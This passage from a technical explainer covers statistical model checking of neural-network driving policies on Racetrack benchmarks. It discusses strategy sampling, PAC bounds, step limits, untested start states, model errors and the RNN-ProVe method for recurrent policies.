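| Racetrack, Barto-big | 1.82 million | 46 s | 4.8–8.8 s | infinite |
| Racetrack, Barto-big, larger | 59 million | over 1 hour | 6–20 s | unknown |

Sampling took seconds even for models with billions of states, but the result could be far from the best one. The shortfall was infinite for every setting on nine of the 13 Racetrack instances with a known optimum. This happens when the quantity being minimized has an optimum of 0 and every sampled strategy gives a higher value, so it does not show how large the difference is. Still, a random strategy is unlikely to drive well. If a third of the actions are good at each of ten decisions, only 1 strategy in 59,049 gets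 all ten right, and each experiment sampled fewer than 10,000.

Trying more strategies with fewer runs each usually gave better results. The setting with 3,333 initial strategies and 30 runs per strategy did best in most comparisons. The most successful algorithm, which replaces discarded strategies with new ones, produced the best result on 28 of 37 instances.

To check a neural network, one would let the network drive its own car and sample strategies only for the other agents. Causing a crash may take far fewer correct choices than driving a whole route, so sampling could work better in this setup. The published DSMC experiments did not test this combination.

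### Guarantees in both directions

An upper bound on the worst case requires information about untried strategies. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) compute such a bound by learning part of the model during simulation. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the true value lies within the computed bounds with a chosen probability.

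For an adversary that tries to cause a crash, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives every state a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on the worst-case crash probability, and sets the lower bound of crash states to 1.
2. It simulates a run, choosing the actions that look most dangerous according to the upper bounds, and counts where each action leads.
3. It uses the counts to bound the transition probabilities, then updates the bounds of the states on the run. Any probability that the counts leave uncertain goes to the safest outcome for the lower bound and the most dangerous one for the upper bound.
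4. It looks for groups of states where a run can stay forever, and lowers their upper bounds if these are too high.
5. It repeats this until the two bounds for the start state are less than ε apart.

If the network's choices are fixed, only the adversary's choices remain, so the model is an MDP. The algorithm can also handle stochastic games, where one player tries to reach the goal and another tries to prevent it.

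The algorithm by Ashok and colleagues needs only a lower limit p_min on the nonzero transition probabilities, not their exact values. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee could need so many simulation steps that running them would take longer than the age of the universe, even for a Markov chain with 12 states. The newer algorithm often gave reasonably precise results within minutes on realistic benchmarks.

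The guarantee requires storing counts and bounds for every state the runs visit, so memory use can again grow with the state space. It can also require many visits. To bound 10,000 transition probabilities to within 0.01, with a joint error probability of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 61,000 samples for each. A JANI model already contains the probabilities, so a checker can skip the learning step and run the same search with exact numbers.

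### Runs that never end

A step limit lowers both the estimated goal probability and the estimated crash probability, and the lower crash estimate makes the policy look safer than it is. If modes counts a car still circling at step 10,000 as one that will never crash, the result leaves out any later crash.

Reporting the undecided runs separately shows how large the error can be. Suppose 16,600 of 18,445 runs reach the goal, 1,000 crash and 845 are still undecided at the limit. The share that would eventually reach the goal is between 90.0% and 94.6%, and the share that would eventually crash is between 5.4% and 10.0%. Sampling error widens both ranges slightly. If the undecided share is well below ε, the limit has little effect on the estimates.

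A higher limit helps if the cars eventually stop circling. If they never do, the checker has to detect the loop. With the model available, it can list every possible outcome in each state of a suspected loop, and if none leads out, the run will stay there forever. The simplest case is a stationary car whose network always chooses not to accelerate, since its only next state is the current one. Larger loops require storing more states, which gives up part of the memory advantage of simulation.

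If the transition probabilities are unknown, p_min, a lower bound on the probability of every possible outcome, can still give statistical evidence that a loop has no exit. Suppose p_min is 0.1. If an action can leave the loop, the probability that it fails to do so in 66 attempts is at most 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.1%. Every action in the loop needs this many attempts. If nothing is known about the system, no number of steps is enough, because an exit could be arbitrarily unlikely.

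Another method stops each run with a small probability at each step and corrects the result for the early stops. Ashok and colleagues point out that its guarantee requires knowing how quickly the chain settles into its long-run behaviour, which is as hard to compute as the original probability. D'Argenio and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only models in which runs end with probability 1 under every strategy.

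### Start states nobody tried

A good result from one start state does not guarantee a good result from a neighbouring cell, where the network may select a different action and take a different route.

Sampled runs give some information about the states they pass through. If the network is memoryless, the crash probability from the start is at least the probability of visiting a state multiplied by the crash probability from that state. If the crash probability from the start is 0.01, a state that half the runs visit has a crash probability of at most 0.02, but a state that only 1 run in 200 visits could lead to a crash every time.

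The Racetrack heat maps cover every free cell, but only with the car at rest, so a cell that looks safe on the map may be dangerous at speed 4. The Saarland group treats each cell as a region of the state space, represented by one state, and leaves open how to divide the states in other applications.

Testing a policy from random start states gives a statistical guarantee. If an engineer picks 59 start states at random and the policy is good enough from all of them, then with 95% confidence it is good enough from at least 95% of all start states, assuming the individual checks are correct. Reducing the share of start states that may still be bad from 5% to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples, and the remaining bad states may still be the ones that matter most.

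A proof over regions, like the one for the collision-avoidance system, covers every start state in the model. Marzari and colleagues note that the approximation error in such methods grows with the number of steps, so the bound can become too loose to be useful. An engineer could use simulation to find where the policy does badly, then attempt a proof for a smaller set of allowed start states.

### Errors in the model

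More simulated runs do not correct a wrong model. Suppose an engineer tests a real car's brakes on a slippery road 1,000 times, and they fail 200 times. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 17.5% to 22.5%. In the earlier example, where all four braking actions have to work, the success probability is then between 36% (0.775⁴) and 46% (0.825⁴). Simulating the model with a failure rate of exactly 20% gives 41% with an error of one percentage point, which greatly understates the uncertainty.

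The simplest remedy is to repeat the simulation with several failure rates. Testing only the highest and lowest is not always enough, because more noise sometimes helps, as it did for the cars stuck near the start of Barto-big.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* describes how PRISM can compute the worst and best cases directly if the model is an interval MDP, here one in which braking fails with a probability between 0.175 and 0.225. The state space must be small enough to enumerate. The result can also be more pessimistic than necessary, because the calculation allows a different failure rate in each state even if the real road has the same rate everywhere.

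Intervals do not help when the model leaves out a behaviour. If the model has no pedestrians, trying every possible failure rate for the brakes will not show how the network reacts to a pedestrian.

### Partial observation and memory

The Saarland group gives the network the full state in its experiments and leaves partial observation and camera images to future work.

For a network that receives only some of the variables as input, strategy sampling offers a fairer comparison than P_max. If the hash function receives only those variables, every sampled strategy uses the same information as the network. The best strategy found shows what is achievable with that information, although a better one may exist.

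Recurrent networks keep a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what they have observed so far. Each state of the induced Markov chain must then include this list, which can make the chain far too large to enumerate. A simulator only has to store the current list during each run and reset it before the next. Starting a run in the middle of the track is harder, because in normal driving the network may never be there with a freshly reset list. A heat map could then show weaknesses that the policy does not have in use, or miss ones that it does.

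In May 2026, Marzari and Marchesini introduced RNN-ProVe, which checks recurrent policies for an undesired action under a fixed observation, such as driving forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. The method collects hidden states by running the policy and trains a classifier to recognise which ones can occur. It then samples hidden states, keeps those the classifier accepts and measures how many lead to the undesired action. Statistical bounds determine how many samples it needs for a chosen error and confidence.

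In experiments with one agent and with cooperating agents, RNN-ProVe gave more informative results than existing tools, which bound the hidden state with a box.

The result is a share of the possible hidden states, not the probability that a run fails. If 2% of the possible hidden states lead to the undesired action, but the policy is in one of them 20% of the time when it meets the obstacle, it makes the mistake ten times as often as it would if every possible hidden state were equally likely. For several agents, the method reports the value for the worst one. If ten agents each have an independent 1% chance of making a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%.

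Estimating how often whole runs fail still requires simulating the recurrent policy in its environment. RNN-ProVe could help choose start states, because its classifier can reject hidden states that do not fit the situation.
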